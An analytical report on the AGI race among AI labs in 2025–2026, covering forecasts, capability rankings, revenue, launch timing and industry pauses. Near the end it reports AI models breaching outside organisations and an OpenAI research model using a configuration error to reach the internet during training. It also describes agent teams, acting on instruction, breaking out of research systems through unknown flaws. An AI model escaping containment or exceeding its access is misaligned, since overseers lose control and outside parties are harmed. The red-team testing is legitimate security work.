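In a podcast interview in September 2025, Zuckerberg gave an unusually clear account of how a forecast affected Meta's spending. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the greater risk. If Meta prepared for superintelligence in five years and it became possible in three, he said, the company would be out of position for what he thought would be the most important new technology. He was partly justifying the spending to shareholders.

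Shortly after publishing his forecast, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A critical article in Lawfare pointed out that he was using his own thesis to raise money. The fund shows that investors believed him, but it may not have helped one lab against another, because chip and energy companies can supply several labs.

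*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project backed by OpenAI and others, as an example of investment justified by the need to stay in the race. Its backers may have justified it that way, but OpenAI also needed more computers to serve its existing customers.

The best-documented effect on hiring comes from the summer of 2025, when Meta was making enormous offers to researchers. On 30 June, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, writing that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and listing recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two days earlier, *Wired* had published a message to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen wrote that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that OpenAI was adjusting its pay.

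Meta's hiring made a rival spend more to keep its staff. It is less certain that the forecast caused the hiring, because Llama 4 had just disappointed developers and Meta needed stronger researchers anyway.

Belief in a race can also lead researchers to quit. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, writing that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but stayed, saying he believed the company was trying its best.

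Companies have made claims about an AI race when dealing with governments. According to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

The idea of a large public project came back in 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner's essay with making the idea mainstream, although people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes. The government did not set up such a project, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global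 dominance in AI. The plan called for fewer regulatory barriers and faster construction of AI infrastructure.

OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan. It gave the need to beat China as a reason to speed up data-centre construction and relax copyright limits on training data, both of which it would have wanted even without a Chinese rival.

It is harder to show that such arguments decided a policy. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Still, an argument about China that helps defeat a safety rule can make American companies compete less carefully, because all of them then face weaker rules.

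Most claims about how these forecasts affect safety work are assertions. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, argues in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that a close race between countries would have the same result. Both claims are plausible, but neither is evidence that a forecast made a particular company skip a particular test.

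The nearest thing to direct evidence is a February 2025 memo by Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders. He told staff working on its Gemini models that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and recommended working about 60 hours a week, *The New York Times* reported. According to *The Verge*, he also complained about "nanny products" overrun with filters. However, loosening the filters on a chatbot's answers is different from skipping tests for dangerous abilities, and the memo contains no evidence that Google skipped such tests.

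OpenAI's nine days of testing for GPT-4o are better evidence that competition with a rival can leave less time for safety work, though people at OpenAI could have wanted to launch before Google's conference without believing in AGI.

### What forecasters expect now

In October 2025 Altman announced unusually precise internal goals for OpenAI: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, though this was its own judgement. An intern that still needs direction is also much less capable than a researcher that can run a project.

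Around the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AGI was 2028, a year later than in the story. By November 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. In April 2026 he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, which was fast enough to support earlier dates again.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong records in forecasting competitions ("superforecasters"), gets much later dates.

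| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |

The institute's dates are medians that assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the typical expert thought 80% likely. Its definition is also demanding, since AI would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every such occupation. Someone could therefore expect OpenAI to meet its target and still accept a date in the 2040s for AI that is better than top lawyers, accountants and managers. The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap, because Kokotajlo expects automated research to lead quickly to AI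 that can do everything else. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating AI progress.

None of these forecasts ranks the companies. OpenAI's target applies only to OpenAI, and OpenBrain is a fictional company. The prediction market Polymarket lets people bet on which company will have the top-ranked model on a public leaderboard on a given date, but those bets cover only released models.

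A market on who will build AGI first would be harder to settle, because traders need an agreed way to decide who has won. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said "we're there", which would presumably have started an argument over whether to pay out. The price could also be misleading if traders expected money to matter less after AGI.

### How company leaders' earlier forecasts turned out

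Most leaders' forecasts of AGI haven't come due, but several shorter ones have.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | It could beat most people at some tasks but still failed at many that people find easy |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Many programmers adopted agents; most other work changed much less |
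| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Not true of the industry; in October he said it was true at Anthropic and some other companies |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI would have an automated research intern by September 2026 | OpenAI said it did |

These forecasts were mostly right about what kind of abilities AI would gain, but they expected widespread use too early. But a few well-known examples can't establish a track record, and it's debatable whether three of the four came true. A claim about AI writing code is fairly easy to check within one company but nearly impossible worldwide.

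Company leaders have made fewer clear forecasts about how the companies will rank. Musk made an unusually definite one in 2018, when he put OpenAI's chance against Google at "0%". OpenAI became a leading company after changing its funding.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judges that Aschenbrenner's dated predictions have held up better on computing and energy than on politics. For instance, Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading labs, and it hasn't. He also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Outsiders can't easily check this prediction, because a successful spy would keep the leak secret.

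### Who gains from which forecast

A forecast that AGI is near helps a company raise money. A large loss this year looks like an investment in a much larger return if AGI is three years away, but like a sign of a failing business if it is thirty years away. The forecast also helps the company recruit people who want to be there when AGI is built, and gives officials a reason to talk to it.

Companies can benefit from describing AI cautiously. A company that calls AI an ordinary product gives legislators less reason to regulate it and is harder to embarrass later. Listed companies also have to avoid promises that could get them sued.

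The debate over selling chips to China shows how forecasts can match the interests of the people making them. Amodei, who expects powerful AI soon, has called for tighter export controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, calls the controls "misguided". Its position is easier to defend if AGI is far off. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". But a company doesn't always stick to the forecast that seems to suit it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined the talk of AGI's arrival when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

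A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Amodei may want export controls because he sincerely expects AGI, and he may have joined the industry for the same reason. A forecast deserves more trust when it is specific enough to be proved wrong and the forecaster would lose something if it were. OpenAI's target of March 2028 meets this standard fairly well, although OpenAI will again be the first to judge whether it has met the target.

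### A race that people talk into existence

In 2018, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about calling AI development a race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of the United States and China racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Many of the people promoting this story stood to gain from it through investments or looser regulation.

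In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he said the real race to AGI was between companies, mostly American, competing "against each other". If he is right, a company that says it must hurry because of China may be using a foreign threat to excuse a domestic rivalry.

Chinese policy provides evidence for his view. A Transformer article that draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that China's main plan for using AI across its economy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to. Its latest five-year plan does mention exploring ways to develop general AI, but cautiously.

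Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) have all said they want to pursue AGI. Their companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But DeepSeek has shown that a fairly small company can alarm the leaders, so funding is an imperfect guide to how much of a threat a company poses.

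A false claim about a race can become true if people act on it. If American officials believe that China is racing, they may restrict its access to chips and loosen the rules on their own labs. Chinese officials could then reasonably conclude that the United States is trying to dominate them, and start the state project that the Americans feared. Leicht argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that AI's rapid move into national security is a choice that people wrongly present as inevitable.

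The prophecy is only partly self-fulfilling for the companies, because they would compete for customers and researchers anyway. But OpenAI's founders feared that Google would win, and by acting on that fear they gave Google another serious rival.

Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race to AGI might be safer than a slower one. She sees the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the dangerous time, because countries have to guess what their rivals can do and may miscalculate. Her argument for transparency is stronger than her argument for speed, since rivals could also be more open about their capabilities in a slower race. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that a country might attack a rival because it wrongly believes the rival is close to a decisive weapon.

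Talk of a race in one country can weaken the case for slowing down in the other. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of the American plan made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. In September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited China as his reason not to pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

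## 2025 to 2026: Who has led, and whether releases answer one another

Chinese companies have been further behind than people usually assume when they argue for hurrying, as Bessent does. Since 2023 every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. The leading American companies are much closer to one another, and in late 2026 the gap between the best two was too small for the index to measure.

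### How the index works

Epoch has to compare models that took different tests, much as an examiner might have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its solution comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the score a model should get on a test is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))).

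As in CAISI's similar method, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. A test's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A company could therefore make the same improvement look small or large by choosing which test to advertise.

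Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using results from more than 50 tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Some of the results come from the developers, who may report only the flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent rankings. It can't do much about developers who train their models to do well on particular tests. A specialised model can also be excellent in its field and still get a low overall score.

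### Seventeen leaders, three companies

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI calculated that these models stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, and as a sign of much fiercer competition. But in eight of those cases, OpenAI overtook its own model. Adding up the days each company led, using the release dates that Epoch AI lists, gives a different impression.

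| Company | Days in the lead, 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026 | Share | Longest unbroken lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 668 | 80% | 216 days |
| Anthropic | 124 | 15% | 84 days |
| Google | 39 | 5% | 23 days |

The median lead for a company was about eleven weeks, and OpenAI's longest lead lasted seven months. Individual models lead only briefly, partly because companies release them more often. If a company splits one big improvement into three smaller releases, each model will lead for a short time, even if no rival has come any closer.

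Some of the changes of leader may not have happened. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 and GPT-4 scored 126.2, but GPT-4's true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 121 to 130. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only clear increases.

### How much time a gap is worth

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a two-point lead equals about 1.7 months of progress (2/14 of a year). The same lead would equal less time if the top score were rising faster.

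| Period | Points a year | Time equal to two points |
|---|---|---|
| Models without reasoning, 2023 to early 2025 | 6 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 | 1.7 months |
| If progress has since doubled | 28 | 0.9 months |

The last row is there because the pace of progress may have doubled. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated Anthropic from inside the company. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide range of 1.3 to three times as fast. If METR is right, a company with the same lead in points now has about half as long to use it.

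The conversion also doesn't show how soon a particular rival will catch up. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model, a lead that converts to 2.4 months. OpenAI passed it after 23 days because it already had another model nearly ready.

Measurement error is often larger than the lead. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the top spot from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. In one of Epoch's later tables, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0, and in its September table Fable 5 led again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Neither model had changed, but Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in, which can flip the order of two nearly equal models. A gap of 0.8 points equals about three weeks of progress, while the 90% range around each score extends about three points either way, or 2.6 months.

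Two models may differ in ability even if their score ranges overlap. If both took mostly the same tests, an error in estimating the tests' difficulty will shift both scores in the same direction and leave the gap between them unchanged. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch has since adopted a statistical method that lets it compare two models directly. Even so, a lead of less than a point is too small to plan around.

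### Level at the end of 2026

By 26 November 2026, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored about 174, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026). Epoch AI's trend line from September, extended to 3 December, reaches only 168.8. The two companies were therefore more than four months ahead of that trend, though their scores were still just inside the 165 to 175 range that Epoch had expected for the next leading model. Some of the jump may come from Epoch's change of method.

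The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has had different companies at the top than Epoch's index. PYMNTS reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on it in mid-November, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had led that index without leading Epoch's, which is a good reason not to trust small differences on either. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have about equally good claims to the best released model.

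### How a ranking can mislead

The ranking can depend on what the testers measure. METR estimates the longest programming tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. It put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2. On Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 was only 1.7 points above GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day as Opus 4.6, scored higher than both.

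METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from five to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do some of the hardest tasks in the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this made it hard to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The problem gets worse at the frontier, so testers measure the leading models least precisely.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The foundation published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and treats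 the lower one as the fair comparison between companies.

Both scores are real, and a customer who plans to use OpenAI's software may care more about the higher one. But if a rival's model scored 80% with the standard software, OpenAI could still advertise a score almost 20 points higher, even though the rival's model would be well ahead of Astra on the organisers' comparison.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text, including an unreleased one. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so a lower number means better predictions. By Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.6 Sol was at about 0.83, GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.76 and the unreleased model at 0.73.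 On this measure, the unreleased model improved on Astra by almost half as much as Astra had improved on Sol.

We can't use perplexity scores to judge whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, because each lab measures perplexity on its own data and may split text differently. The scores also don't reflect improvements from later training and from reasoning. Zvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score despite being almost three years apart, and nobody would call those models equally capable.

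Pachocki acknowledged that publishing gave "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In the racing model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, such a disclosure makes the race less intense if it reveals a wide gap and more intense if the gap is narrow.

### Revenue, users and computers

Anthropic clearly led in revenue in 2026. The figures below are from Asianet Newsable, which took OpenAI's from The Information because OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts.

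| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First half | $16.2 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| First nine months | $33.2 billion | $22.4 billion |

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter. If that growth rate continues, OpenAI will reach $17 billion a quarter about four months after Anthropic did. At the previous quarter's 18% growth rate, it would get there about ten months after Anthropic.

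Accounting rules could explain part of the revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. AI companies sell some of their services through cloud providers, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, the AI company may record either revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 or revenue of only $80, depending on whether it or the provider counts as the seller. In this example, two companies with identical sales could report revenues 25% apart. This probably can't explain the whole gap, because cloud providers would have to keep about 41% of everything Anthropic's customers paid to bring its $17 billion down to $10 billion.

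Reported losses differ even more. Pejic put OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at 24 times Anthropic's, but warned that the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable.

Some of the best-known comparisons come from investors in the companies being compared. The 55% figure for Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. That figure leaves out much of Google's AI business, because Google often sells AI as part of its office software and cloud services. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first backers, told an interviewer that revenue matters less than the number of tokens a company processes, and that OpenAI's lower prices were increasing its share of tokens.

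Khosla has a point, because a company may accept less revenue now to gain customers. But token counts are a poor measure of value, because a model that needs twice as many tokens to do the same job looks twice as important. Parekh found that the two companies' top models have the same list price, so any price advantage OpenAI has must come from its cheaper models or from discounts.

ChatGPT's lead among the general public is shrinking. In India, the biggest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, downloads of Claude rose more than 15-fold in a year while downloads of ChatGPT fell 21%, according to Sensor Tower figures that Asianet Newsable cited. Download figures exaggerate the change because people who already have ChatGPT don't need to download it again, and because a 15-fold rise is easier from a small base.

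Computing capacity is harder to compare. Parekh counts about $895 billion in computing commitments for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's total is about twice the cloud commitments in its prospectus, so he presumably includes other agreements. Both totals cover spending promised over many years, so we can't infer from them how many chips either company has running today. Google designs its own chips and may get more computing for each dollar. Capacity alone isn't enough to lead, since SpaceX had the largest cluster in November but not the best model.

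### OpenAI's "code red"

The close rankings don't show that the companies react to one another. The best-known example of such a reaction from this period is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025.

On 1 December, Altman told staff in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red", the phrase Google's managers had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. *The Wall Street Journal* and The Information reported that he wanted employees to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. OpenAI would put off work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

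The alarm had a reasonable basis. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on Epoch's index, with a range of 151.3 to 155.1. OpenAI's main model at the time, GPT-5.1, scored 149.6, and the top of its range was 150.8. Gemini's lead equaled nearly three months of progress and was one of the few in these years that clearly exceeded the measurement error.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The code red had begun ten days earlier, so it could have affected only the last stages of the work. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, told reporters that the model had been in development for many months, and that the extra attention had helped but wasn't the reason for the release date. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model.

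Altman's memo is strong evidence that a rival's release changed what OpenAI worked on, but weaker evidence of racing. Postponing advertisements to improve a chatbot is normal competition, and the employees in the newspaper's report wanted to make the model better, which doesn't mean they wanted more safety tests. But if the report is right, OpenAI launched sooner than some of its staff thought wise.

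Altman said within weeks that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI less than he had feared. He expected the company to declare this kind of emergency once or twice a year.

### Whether launches cluster

In 2026, the companies often released models within days of each other. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at the same time and that Anthropic moved its launch up by 15 minutes. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the same week, according to Zvi's *AI #190*.

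If the report is right, Anthropic surely launched 15 minutes earlier in reaction to OpenAI, but the change could have affected only the publicity, because no company would skip a safety test to save 15 minutes. The timing of the other launches may instead be coincidence, because the companies now release so many models.

Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from four companies between 1 January and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. Suppose the companies had picked their dates at random. Google's three rivals released 33 models in 322 days. For any Google launch, the days within two days of it, before or after, make a window of five days. The expected number of rival models in that window is

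33 × 5/322 ≈ 0.51,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.51), or about 40%. Google should therefore expect about four of its 11 models to come out within two days of a rival's, even if no company paid any attention to the others.

The assumption of random dates is too simple in two ways. Companies often release several models at once, as OpenAI did with the three versions of GPT-5.6, so there are fewer launches than models. If OpenAI's 14 models came out on about ten days and its rivals grouped theirs to the same degree, the chance of a rival launch within two days falls to about 31%. But companies also rarely launch at weekends, which concentrates their releases on fewer days. If all 33 models are counted separately and only weekdays are included, the chance for a Wednesday launch would be about 51%.

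The actual dates can be checked against chance. In the table that Epoch AI published in September, the four companies had 22 launch days between them from 1 January to 13 August, counting models released together as one launch. These make 177 possible pairs of launches by different companies. Any one pair has about a 5 in 225 chance of falling within two days of each other, so random timing should produce about 3.9 close pairs. There were four:

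- OpenAI and Anthropic, both on 5 February
- Anthropic on 17 February and Google on 19 February
- Google on 3 March and OpenAI on 5 March
- OpenAI and Meta, both on 9 July

That is almost exactly what we would expect by chance, but the test is weak. Coincidence would be an unlikely explanation only if there were about eight close pairs, so two or three of these four could have been deliberate. Some companies may also avoid a rival's launch day so they don't have to share the attention, which would hide the effect of others choosing that day on purpose.

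Between February 2024 and December 2025, OpenAI lost first place on Epoch's index four times and regained it after 16 to 84 days, with a median of about a month. It usually took about eight weeks to replace its own leading model. This could mean that OpenAI worked faster when it was behind.

It could also be an effect of when the rivals launched. If OpenAI released a better model every eight weeks on a fixed schedule and a rival overtook it on a random day, OpenAI would retake the lead about four weeks later on average, without hurrying its next release. The observed month fits this explanation well, though four cases are too few to rule out the other explanation.

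None of these tests can detect whether a lab shortened its schedule because a rival was close, which is the kind of racing that would matter most. A lab that cut two months might still launch on a day when nobody else did. To detect this, researchers would need to know the lab's original launch date.

An outside auditor could collect this information without making it public. Each lab would give the auditor its planned launch dates and hours of safety testing, and report any later changes. Suppose labs usually delayed their launches by two weeks, but moved them a week earlier whenever a rival released a stronger model. If that pattern held over 20 or 30 launches, it would be hard to explain unless the labs were reacting to their rivals. The auditor could then use the testing hours to check whether labs had cut safety testing to launch sooner.

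Surprise releases would be the best test of whether labs respond to one another. The date of Google's annual conference is public months in advance, so another lab can plan to launch the day before without rushing. Few people expected DeepSeek's R1 to be as good as it was, so if another lab changed its schedule in the week after R1's release, that would be much better evidence that it was reacting.

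## 2026: Companies pause and ask their rivals to do the same

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that sets the safeguards a model needs before release. The clause allowed OpenAI to lower those requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI can use the clause only if it confirms that a rival has released such a model, judges that weakening its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

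A careless rival makes the condition about overall risk easier to meet. If criminals can already get help with hacking from another company's model, OpenAI can argue that a second such model would add little risk. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards above the rival's, but they could end up only slightly above. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, although outsiders could dispute its reasons once it had announced the change.

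Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, to pausing development if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to keep them safe, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, and replaced it with safety goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

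Kaplan's argument fits the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only a leader with a long lead can be careful and still win. But the top two labs have often scored too close together on public tests to tell which is ahead, so a promise that applies only to a clear leader would rarely apply.

### The employees' letter and the summer pauses

By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. The programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that day. The copy lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

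The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to stop. This request was more modest, and perhaps more useful, than the 2023 letter's call for an immediate pause, which nobody knew how to verify. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would design the tools themselves before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder.

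The labs were already dealing with their own accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in July, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then paused some of their work. The table lists these pauses and the year's other delays.

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
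| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and riskier training tasks | Several weeks in the summer for the training tasks |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |
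| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

None of these decisions bound another company. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to the yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the labs had no formal agreement. The main difference is that the labs had no rule against overtaking, which is what lets racing drivers slow down without losing position.

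OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that Sunday that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarises his three steps:

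1. Each lab gives independent evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with help from governments where necessary.
3. Democratic countries seek agreements with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. According to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*, the evaluators would be able to publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from some confidential material. Diario TI also pointed out that the essay contained no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each lab should slow down.

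Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Amodei says he wants this kind of response from a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to stay attractive. He says Anthropic's reputation for a practice helps it recruit, and other companies take an interest in the practice once candidates have turned them down over it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to set this example, which makes its rivals race as well. Both effects can be real. Letting in evaluators does little to reduce a lab's lead, so we can't tell from Altman's promise whether he would match a step that reduced it more.

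Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow. He suggested companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Zuckerberg disagreed more openly. On 15 September he suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported. If every company would delay a dangerous model whatever its rivals did, no agreement would be needed. His example shows that Meta will sometimes delay a model, but not that it would do so at the risk of losing a large share of its customers.

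Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that the company's draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic explained that it had called for slower progress because it expected models that could fully automate AI research, and that Opus 5.5 wasn't one. This is consistent with the essay, since the danger Amodei described is in what a lab does with its best model internally. But Zvi noted that Anthropic also told investors that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which makes it hard to hold the company to the essay.

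### OpenAI's September pause, and the Accord

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. It told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

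OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. A rival that had decided to stay paused for as long as OpenAI did would have unknowingly stayed paused three weeks longer.

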